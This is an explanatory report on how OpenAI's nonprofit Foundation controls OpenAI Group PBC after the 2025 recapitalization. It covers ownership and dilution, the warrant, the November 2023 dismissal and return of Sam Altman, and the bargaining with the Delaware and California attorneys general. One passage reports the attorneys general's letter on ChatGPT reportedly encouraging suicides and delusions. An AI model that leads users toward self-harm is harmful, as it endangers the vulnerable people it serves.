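# Nonprofit control of OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalization and the conditions set by two state attorneys general

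## The OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls, and the officials who supervise it

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, consists of two main corporations: a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a for-profit company called OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the AI models. The Foundation holds only about a quarter of the company's shares but controls it because the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 that it had completed the recapitalization that created this structure. It had turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (the "PBC" in the name) and divided the shares among the nonprofit, Microsoft, employees and other investors.

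The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had each examined OpenAI's plans for more than a year. They agreed not to oppose the final version in return for commitments on control of the company, safety and the nonprofit's assets. How much those commitments matter depends largely on whether they constrain Sam Altman, the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day and holds a seat on the Foundation's board. If they only restate powers that OpenAI's directors already had, Altman is about as free as before.

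### Directors, duties and a charity without owners

An ordinary business corporation has stockholders, who own it, elect its directors and receive whatever profits it pays out. A nonprofit corporation can earn money but has no such owners. The directors of a tax-exempt charity may not take a cut of its earnings for themselves, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability explained in The Conversation in February 2026. The money has to serve the purpose in the charity's founding document.

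The Foundation's purpose, or mission, as OpenAI calls it, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. The company has the same mission. The wording matters because officials and courts can hold a charity to its purpose. The scholar in The Conversation noticed that OpenAI's tax forms for 2022 and 2023 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity" but that the 2024 form omitted "safely", and concluded that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. That conclusion seems too strong, because the mission line on a tax form is a summary and not the legal purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

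The board of directors has legal authority over a corporation, nonprofit or not. It meets from time to time, approves the largest decisions, and hires a chief executive to do the rest. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but in practice it also depends on him, since most of what directors know about the organization comes from him and the people who report to him.

OpenAI has two boards. The Foundation's directors choose the company's directors, who can dismiss the company's chief executive, Altman. According to *Our structure*, OpenAI's public account of the arrangement, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, so if they refused to dismiss Altman, it could appoint successors to do it. This formal arrangement is a little misleading, because the two boards had almost entirely the same members when the deal closed.

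Directors on either board owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of anyone who manages something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put private interests ahead of the organization's. Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, which usually comes down to the value of the shares, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose. Courts give directors a lot of room for honest, informed decisions, so fiduciary duty seldom determines what a board must decide and mostly serves as a check on self-dealing and neglect.

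A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with stockholders, but its founding document names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The law does not set the weights. As The Conversation points out, the board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report about the good and harm the company does. PBC status therefore mainly gives directors discretion. They could justify giving up revenue for safety to stockholders, and would have a fairly good defense to everyone else if they did the reverse. Only stockholders, not ordinary members of the public, can sue the directors of a Delaware PBC for striking the balance badly. OpenAI Group also has a stricter rule, which requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders'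 financial interests, on safety and security issues.

### Why the attorneys general come in

When the directors of a business breach their duties, stockholders have a reason and a right to sue. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to act. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Courts will not normally hear a suit from a citizen who merely believes that a charity has strayed from its purpose, though a director, or sometimes a donor with a special stake, may be able to sue. The law instead gives the state the job of enforcement, and in Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits.

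Delaware and California each have a claim to supervise OpenAI. The Foundation and the company are both incorporated in Delaware, whose law governs their internal affairs, meaning what their founding documents require and what duties their directors owe. Both have their headquarters in California, whose attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, wherever they incorporated. Bonta told Fortune that the concessions he obtained would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose, that OpenAI would prioritize safety, and that it would stay in California. The promise to stay helps protect his office's position, because California has a weaker basis for supervising a charity that moves out.

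An attorney general can ask questions, investigate and go to court, but only after learning that something is wrong. The office does not run the charity or vote on when to release a model. For the 2025 review, Jennings's office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, which suggests how much help a state needs to follow a company like OpenAI.

### Who owns the company

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and Fortune valued Microsoft's at about $135 billion. Both figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion.

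These percentages have since fallen because OpenAI keeps selling new shares, which dilutes existing holdings. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. The Japanese investor SoftBank paid the last installment of its $30 billion part of that round on 1 October, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to 13%, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. Microsoft's share fell to 25% in June and 24% in September, according to a 28 October filing that Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported, citing the technology site TechCrunch. Microsoft did not explain the drop, but new shares are the obvious cause.

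OpenAI's description of its structure gives only the Foundation's stake at closing, which was 26%. The current stake can be roughly estimated from Microsoft's. If neither holder has bought or sold shares, the new shares that diluted Microsoft's stake from 27% to 24% would have diluted the Foundation's to about 23%, though rounding in the inputs could move that estimate by a point either way.

| Holder | October 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
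| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about 23% (estimate) |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 24% |
| SoftBank | part of the 47% below | 13% |
| Employees and other investors | 47%, including SoftBank | about 40% (remainder) |

A further round began in November. The first $11 billion was raised at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Within a week the total had reached $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. That is little more than 1% of the valuation, so the round hardly changes the figures in the table. The stock market listing that CNBC's sources expect in 2027 could change them more.

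This dilution does not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. That power comes from a separate class of stock, the Class N shares, and the Foundation would keep it even if its stake fell to 10%. The stake measures only the Foundation's claim on the company's value, so The Conversation is wrong to infer from the 26% figure that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. Other investors have influence whether or not they can remove directors, because OpenAI needs their capital and services. Microsoft, for example, booked $10 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, Infobae reports.

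Altman seems to own no equity in OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that he was not taking equity in the new company. A widely shared table of OpenAI's stockholders, which The VC Corner discussed, lists his stake as "None/Pending", but it adds little evidence because it is labeled as estimated and reconstructed, and it puts SoftBank at 11.75% where CNA gives 13%. If the reports are right, any power Altman has over the company comes from his office, his seat on the Foundation's board, and the people who want him there, rather than from votes attached to shares.

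### The warrant and the Foundation's money

Besides its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant, a contractual right to get more shares later at a price fixed now. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price exceeds that threshold at that date, the more it will receive. If the tenfold rise is measured from the October 2025 price, OpenAI would have to be worth at least $5 trillion, and more if it keeps issuing shares. The November 2026 valuation is two and a half times the one at closing, but the share price has only a little more than doubled because there are now more shares.

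OpenAI's description does not give the number of shares the warrant could bring, and the *November update* from the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain lists it as a "warrant of unspecified value". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion of equity plus rights to about $26.8 billion of shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant, at its estimated present worth. The Foundation's 26% stake does not include them.

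Critics and OpenAI also disagree about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The old structure capped investors' profits, and according to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the nonprofit held about 2% of the equity plus a right to all profits above the cap. If AGI had turned out to be as lucrative as OpenAI hoped, nearly all the profits would have gone to the nonprofit. The 2025 deal exchanged that claim for a 26% stake and the warrant. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued, in a post that Transformer cites, that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI replies that the warrant makes up the difference because it would pay out in the high-profit scenario the critics have in mind. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how many shares the warrant covers.

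The concentration of the Foundation's wealth in one company matters more for control than the amount. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, almost all of them tied to that company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presented this as an advantage when the deal closed, writing that the better the company does, the more the nonprofit has to give away. But a Foundation director who votes to hold back a profitable model is also voting to shrink the Foundation's endowment. Directors would not lose money personally, at least as directors of the charity, but they would still have an incentive to release the model, and it could be stronger for those who believe in the grants.

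### Three tests for a safeguard

OpenAI claims a great deal for the arrangement. OpenAI, in *Built to benefit everyone*, its announcement of the recapitalization, called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Whether a particular provision constrains the chief executive depends on three questions:

1. Does it give power to someone other than the chief executive?
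2. Did that person already have the power?
3. Does that person have the information, the independence and the willingness to use it?

Many companies make promises without naming anyone to judge whether they have kept them. If such a company promises to take safety seriously, its chief executive will in practice decide what the promise means.

The Foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors is a better check on Altman, because it belongs to a board on which he has one seat among several. But the right is not new in substance. OpenAI itself says the nonprofit has governed and controlled the for-profit since setting it up in 2019. The attorneys general did win a lot compared with OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which the Delaware Department of Justice says would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business altogether. That comparison shows what the two states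 prevented. Whether Altman now answers to anyone he did not answer to before depends on how the new documents differ from the powers the nonprofit's board held before October 2025. The documents could still strengthen an old power if they let an attorney general go to court when the board gives it away.

Whether the directors have the information, independence and willingness to act is the hardest question to settle from documents, because the answer depends on who they are, what the company's staff tell them and what they think would happen if they acted. Even when the holder of a right is independent, the right itself may be limited. Jennings, who does not owe her job to Altman or the Foundation, obtained a commitment that her office will receive advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's corporate governance. The notice gives her time to object to a change but does not, by itself,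 let her stop it.

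## November 2023: the nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive and takes him back

The nonprofit's board has dismissed Altman once, on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. Those directors had full legal authority to dismiss him, so the episode is the best available evidence of how much control that authority gives the board in practice.

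### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because any returns to investors and employees above a cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and later investors were to have different caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which also invested in 2019, was not in the first round.

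The nonprofit controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC, a small company it wholly owned. This company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, meaning it ran the business while the other partners supplied money. It also managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held a 49% stake by 2023. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) compared the arrangement to a belt and suspenders, because the nonprofit held the management rights and had also written the priority of its purpose into the agreements.

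Investors signed agreements that put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's management company could put all the cash flow back into research without owing investors anything. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the operating agreement's advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

These terms were broader than the mission-only rule of 2025, which covers only safety and security issues, because in 2019 the mission came ahead of profit in every decision. OpenAI later gave this priority as a reason for replacing the structure, complaining in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

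The board could dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct. It could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licenses would end. Investors could not vote to remove directors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Most directors would therefore lose no money if OpenAI collapsed, while its investors and employees could lose a great deal.

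### Five days in November

By November 2023 the board had six members, down from eight in 2019. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center. The outsiders had half the votes, so they needed an insider's vote for a majority.

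Sutskever was that insider. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it infeasible while most directors were friendly with him, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, excerpts from his sworn testimony of October 2025 that a user posted on the forum LessWrong. That changed when several directors left for unrelated reasons. Sutskever took his concerns to the three outsiders, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

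Toner's seat was also in question. In October she had published a report that, according to Aprill and colleagues, expressed concern about the pace of AI development and about rivals cutting short their safety reviews after ChatGPT came out. Sutskever remembered it mainly for praising Anthropic, a competitor, and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. Her departure would have left two outsiders among five directors.

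The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the directors' work, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

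By Saturday investors were pushing for Altman's return. At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would not survive without him and that destroying it would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and the others were more receptive, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once.

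On Sunday Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati, who by then was trying to bring Altman back. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter saying that they might resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an online summary of evidence from a later trial. Aprill and colleagues cite a Wired report that put the share at 95%, and the two figures together imply a staff of just under 800. Sutskever himself signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and testified in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

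The employees could make this threat at little risk because Microsoft had offered them jobs. It moved quickly to hire Altman and Brockman, and by 21 November one of its executives was promising OpenAI's staff the same compensation if they followed. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. That was about a third of what OpenAI was worth at the time.

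Staff also had money at stake in Altman's return. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. By 30 November, with Altman back, the sale was on track for January, according to a CNBC report cited in a letter to Bonta from the consumer group Public Citizen (2024). Many employees may have admired Altman and distrusted the board's explanation, but their financial interest in his return makes the letter they signed weaker evidence of that.

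On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI set out the terms on 29 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair and the economist Larry Summers as a director, while Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at first, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

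### The WilmerHale review and the sworn testimony

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. It published a summary of the findings but not the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

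WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also faulted the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

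The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal leaves open whether removing him was reasonable, since boards often dismiss chief executives whose conduct does not compel it. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately recounted the directors' reasons, so they did think he had not been candid. The published summary does not settle whether they were right. The review's supervisors had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but said he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

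After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat, nearly four months after he lost it. It also elected three new directors, tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline is directly relevant to the old board's complaint because it gives directors information that does not pass through the chief executive. The board added the Safety and Security Committee later in 2024.

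More evidence came out in spring 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and were used to not being told about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behavior relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than to a single cause. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied all this and put the trouble down to misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

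Toner's account makes WilmerHale's point about safety less reassuring. The directors may not have objected to any particular product, but a board that learns about its main product from social media cannot judge whether the product is safe.

Sutskever's testimony damages the board's case more than Altman's denial does, because Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed. He said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, which he had not checked with the other people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models, but he had never asked Kwon. He also conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in question, had gone through that review. The memo named people the directors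 might want to question, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about questioning them.

### A valid dismissal that did not last

The dismissal was legally effective. The board had the power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale confirmed that it had acted within that power. Altman returned because the board rehired him; no court found the dismissal invalid. The settlement also left the nonprofit's formal powers intact. In the nonprofit's tax filing for 2023, OpenAI still called it "the governing body for all of OpenAI".

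Public Citizen wrote to Bonta in January 2024 that this authority had become a fiction. It argued that the for-profit had won a fight with the nonprofit, with Microsoft, other investors and employees awaiting their share sale on the for-profit's side. It asked him to investigate whether the business now controlled the charity and, if so, to seek the charity's dissolution. Aprill and colleagues were more cautious, but they also wrote that Altman seemed to have amassed so much power "that he was in charge and not the board".

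The directors agreed to resign. Neither Altman nor Microsoft had the authority to dismiss them, so Public Citizen overstates its case when it says that they "were themselves dismissed". Toner gave part of the reason for their decision when she testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" and made the directors reconsider how they could best serve the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. By then even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in, because the board might otherwise have kept legal control of a company with few employees while the same people built the same technology at Microsoft, where no charity could supervise them.

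The rival explanation is that the board had real power and used it badly. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons, Courthouse News reported. Nadella was not a neutral witness, but Shear, whom the board had appointed, had asked for much the same answers. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the board had not planned for a revolt.

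Better preparation would surely have helped the board, but it might not have saved the decision. Within days the board lost the support of Murati, its main source of evidence, and Sutskever, whose vote had given it a majority. If the board had checked its evidence, secured Murati's public support and warned Microsoft, it might have kept both of them on its side and at least divided the staff. But each of those steps would have meant telling more people, and Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the effort if he heard of it. He may well have been right, given how quickly Altman's supporters organized afterwards. Preparation also would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's ability to hire the staff.

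The episode shows that the board's right to dismiss Altman is weak when employees will leave with him and a rich partner will hire them, though it does not prove that nonprofit control is meaningless. To strengthen the board, a new arrangement would have to give directors better information or make it easier for them to act on what they know.

Altman blamed OpenAI's structure. In December 2023 the Financial Times quoted him as saying that it "clearly has some bugs in it" and that the new board was considering which structure would best serve the mission.

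## 2024 to October 2025: from a plan to end nonprofit control to a plan to keep it

OpenAI's board was already considering a new structure when the company raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. The terms gave OpenAI two years to become a for-profit business. If it missed the deadline, the investment would turn into debt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year on revenue of $3.7 billion, so it would have struggled to repay the money.

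KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that SoftBank attached a similar condition to its promise of tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." In May 2025 its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares.

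Investors could object to the cap on their profits, the nonprofit's control, or both. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, they had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control after it dismissed Altman. The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that a cap of 100 times the investment did much harm, though that cap applied only to first-round investors.

OpenAI had agreed to the deadline, so the deadline is weak evidence that the mission required a restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general, asked them to find out whether the directors had formally approved a funding round with that condition, and what the directors knew at the time.

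### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary stock and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leaders and staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said the existing structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit".

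Under this plan the nonprofit would have had only the votes that came with its shares. Its board could not have dismissed Altman as it did in November 2023, because he would have answered to directors elected by stockholders, most of whom had invested to make money.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, pointed out that the company had not said how it would distribute voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He also worried that the public benefit corporation (PBC) would have too much leeway to become a "normal company" with a well-funded nonprofit alongside it.

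### What the attorneys general could do in court

On 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round and before OpenAI announced its plan, Jennings opened her review in response to news reports. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she had three aims: to put the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to make sure it was treated fairly in money and access to technology. Her outside lawyers and financial advisers at Moelis analyzed the transaction, and her office coordinated with Bonta's.

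Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that the review became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 30 December, three days after OpenAI published its plan, Jennings asked the court for permission to file a brief asserting her authority to review the conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed it, according to Piedmont Exedra. By the following April, Bonta was investigating the plan in California under his powers over nonprofits.

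Delaware law gave Jennings a fairly strong legal position. Not For Private Gain relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, which held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. A transaction that clearly threatens the purpose is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if the directors who approved it had no personal interest in it. On that reading, Jennings could have asked a court to block the plan without proving that any director had acted corruptly.

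Bonta could require witnesses to testify under oath and hand over documents, and could ask a court to protect charitable assets. But OpenAI was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law governs the internal affairs of such corporations. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) conceded this for matters such as bylaws and meetings, but argued that California had the stronger claim over the assets because OpenAI had built them there. OpenAI's lawyers reserved their position, saying there was little point in arguing about it while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general.

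Both attorneys general had bargaining power even without a certain win in court. A lawsuit would have used up the two years that investors had allowed, and new investors would have hesitated to buy stock in a company that a court might later dismantle. That made a promise not to object valuable to OpenAI, so the states could set conditions for it.

Musk had asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused, saying it did not see how his action served the public interest, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI told Gonzalez Rogers about the refusal on 15 April 2025 in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The decision left Bonta in control of California's claims, including the power to settle them. But a judge who thought an attorney general was holding back for political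 reasons could still appoint a "special interest party", Rose Chan Loui, a scholar of nonprofit law, said in *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*.

### Opponents who wanted the money out and opponents who wanted control kept

The San Francisco Foundation and Latino Prosperity led a coalition of California charities and labor groups. They first appealed to Bonta on 29 January 2025, citing estimates that put the nonprofit's assets at as much as $157 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025). On 9 April about 60 members filed the formal petition, which obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

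The petitioners argued that a charity holds its assets in trust for its purpose. By 2019 OpenAI's assets included its research and staff as well as its donations. The nonprofit moved most of its operations into the for-profit that year, which the petitioners thought was lawful only because the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit. They believed the events of November 2023 had shown that the board could no longer use that control. The December plan would end even the board's formal control, which they argued would remove the justification for the 2019 transfer.

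The petitioners also claimed that OpenAI had breached the trust in 2020 by dropping a commitment to open-source technology from its stated purpose. This claim was weaker because OpenAI had promised in its original certificate only to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable".

The coalition wanted Bonta to stop the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and move them to nonprofits independent of OpenAI. It did not ask him to restore the board's authority over the company. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, California regulators similarly demanded independent foundations funded with the value of the charities' assets.

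Not For Private Gain wanted nearly the opposite. More than 30 people signed its April letter, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Other signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The signatories argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could not buy back the same influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

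OpenAI's best argument for the plan was that it needed capital to stay ahead of its rivals, because a nonprofit that controls a company far behind them has little influence over AGI. The signatories answered that staying ahead helps the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a competitor there. They thought the main reason to believe this was nonprofit control, which OpenAI proposed to give up. They also noted that OpenAI's investors had asked for a simpler capital structure, and that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying it required removing nonprofit control.

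The San Francisco coalition's remedy would have created a rich charity with no authority over Altman. The remedy in the Not For Private Gain letter would have kept him under a charity's board and strengthened that board by giving its directors more independence, staff and information.

A group of former employees also tried to make the case in court, but Gonzalez Rogers refused their brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*.

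In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, about a third of OpenAI's total value at the time, which the press reported as $300 billion. Altman immediately rejected the offer, but the petitioners treated it as a minimum value for the assets. A rival's hostile bid is not a reliable measure of fair value, but this one made a much lower figure harder to defend.

The bid may also have changed OpenAI's view of nonprofit control. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover. If the report was right, OpenAI's directors were thinking about a way for the nonprofit to keep control well before they announced that it would.

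### The reversal of 5 May 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new PBC. Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that OpenAI would still drop the profit caps, as the December plan had proposed, and move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors.

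The announcement did not explain what kind of control the nonprofit would have. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that OpenAI could give the nonprofit either a majority of the shares or a separate class of stock with the right to elect most of the board. He said the second option would be more stable, since new stock might later dilute a majority stake. OpenAI had not settled the size of the nonprofit's stake, and Microsoft had not yet agreed to the plan. Bloomberg reported that it was still undecided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors.

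In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that PBC directors would have to balance the mission against profit instead of putting the mission first, whoever appointed them. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who favored profit, but the replacement would have the same legal duty and might reach the same decision. The letter also found no reported case of a stockholder enforcing a Delaware PBC's public benefit in the decade or so since the state's PBC law passed. It asked the states to make the mission the directors' primary duty.

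OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May to answer the San Francisco petition. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) promised that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission or sell itself. On directors' duties, however, the letter only restated the ordinary requirement to balance competing interests.

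The lawyers said it was untrue that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct on 15 May, but the coalition's petition had accurately described OpenAI's plan at the time of filing. The lawyers also argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its equity in the for-profit. They said the nonprofit had received an equity stake for the assets it transferred in 2019, at a fair value based on an independent valuation, and that nobody had diverted that stake to private use. They added that controlling a for-profit did not endanger the nonprofit's tax exemption, since the Mozilla Foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser in much the same way.

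Their strongest argument was that the nonprofit was not giving up control, so there was no sale to price or to stop. They called Musk's offer a sham and said it would have been irrelevant even if sincere. They also quoted the former employees' court brief, which had called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". They could argue that the nonprofit was keeping control only because OpenAI had abandoned the December plan ten days earlier, which suggests that the reversal helped the company as well as its critics.

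The San Francisco coalition was not satisfied. Its leader, Fred Blackwell, still wanted the assets in a public trust "completely separate from any for-profit interests", according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*.

### The safety letter and the last weeks of bargaining

In September 2025 Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, as quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. Safety had been one of Jennings's aims from the start, but she and Bonta now went further and treated harm from a consumer product as a possible breach of a charity's obligations. This gave two officials with no general authority over AI a legal reason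 to ask about it.

OpenAI also had bargaining power. Obsolete reported that OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave California if it did not get its way on the restructuring. Altman said publicly that he had told Bonta in mid-October that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the executives spoke without his approval or he had changed course.

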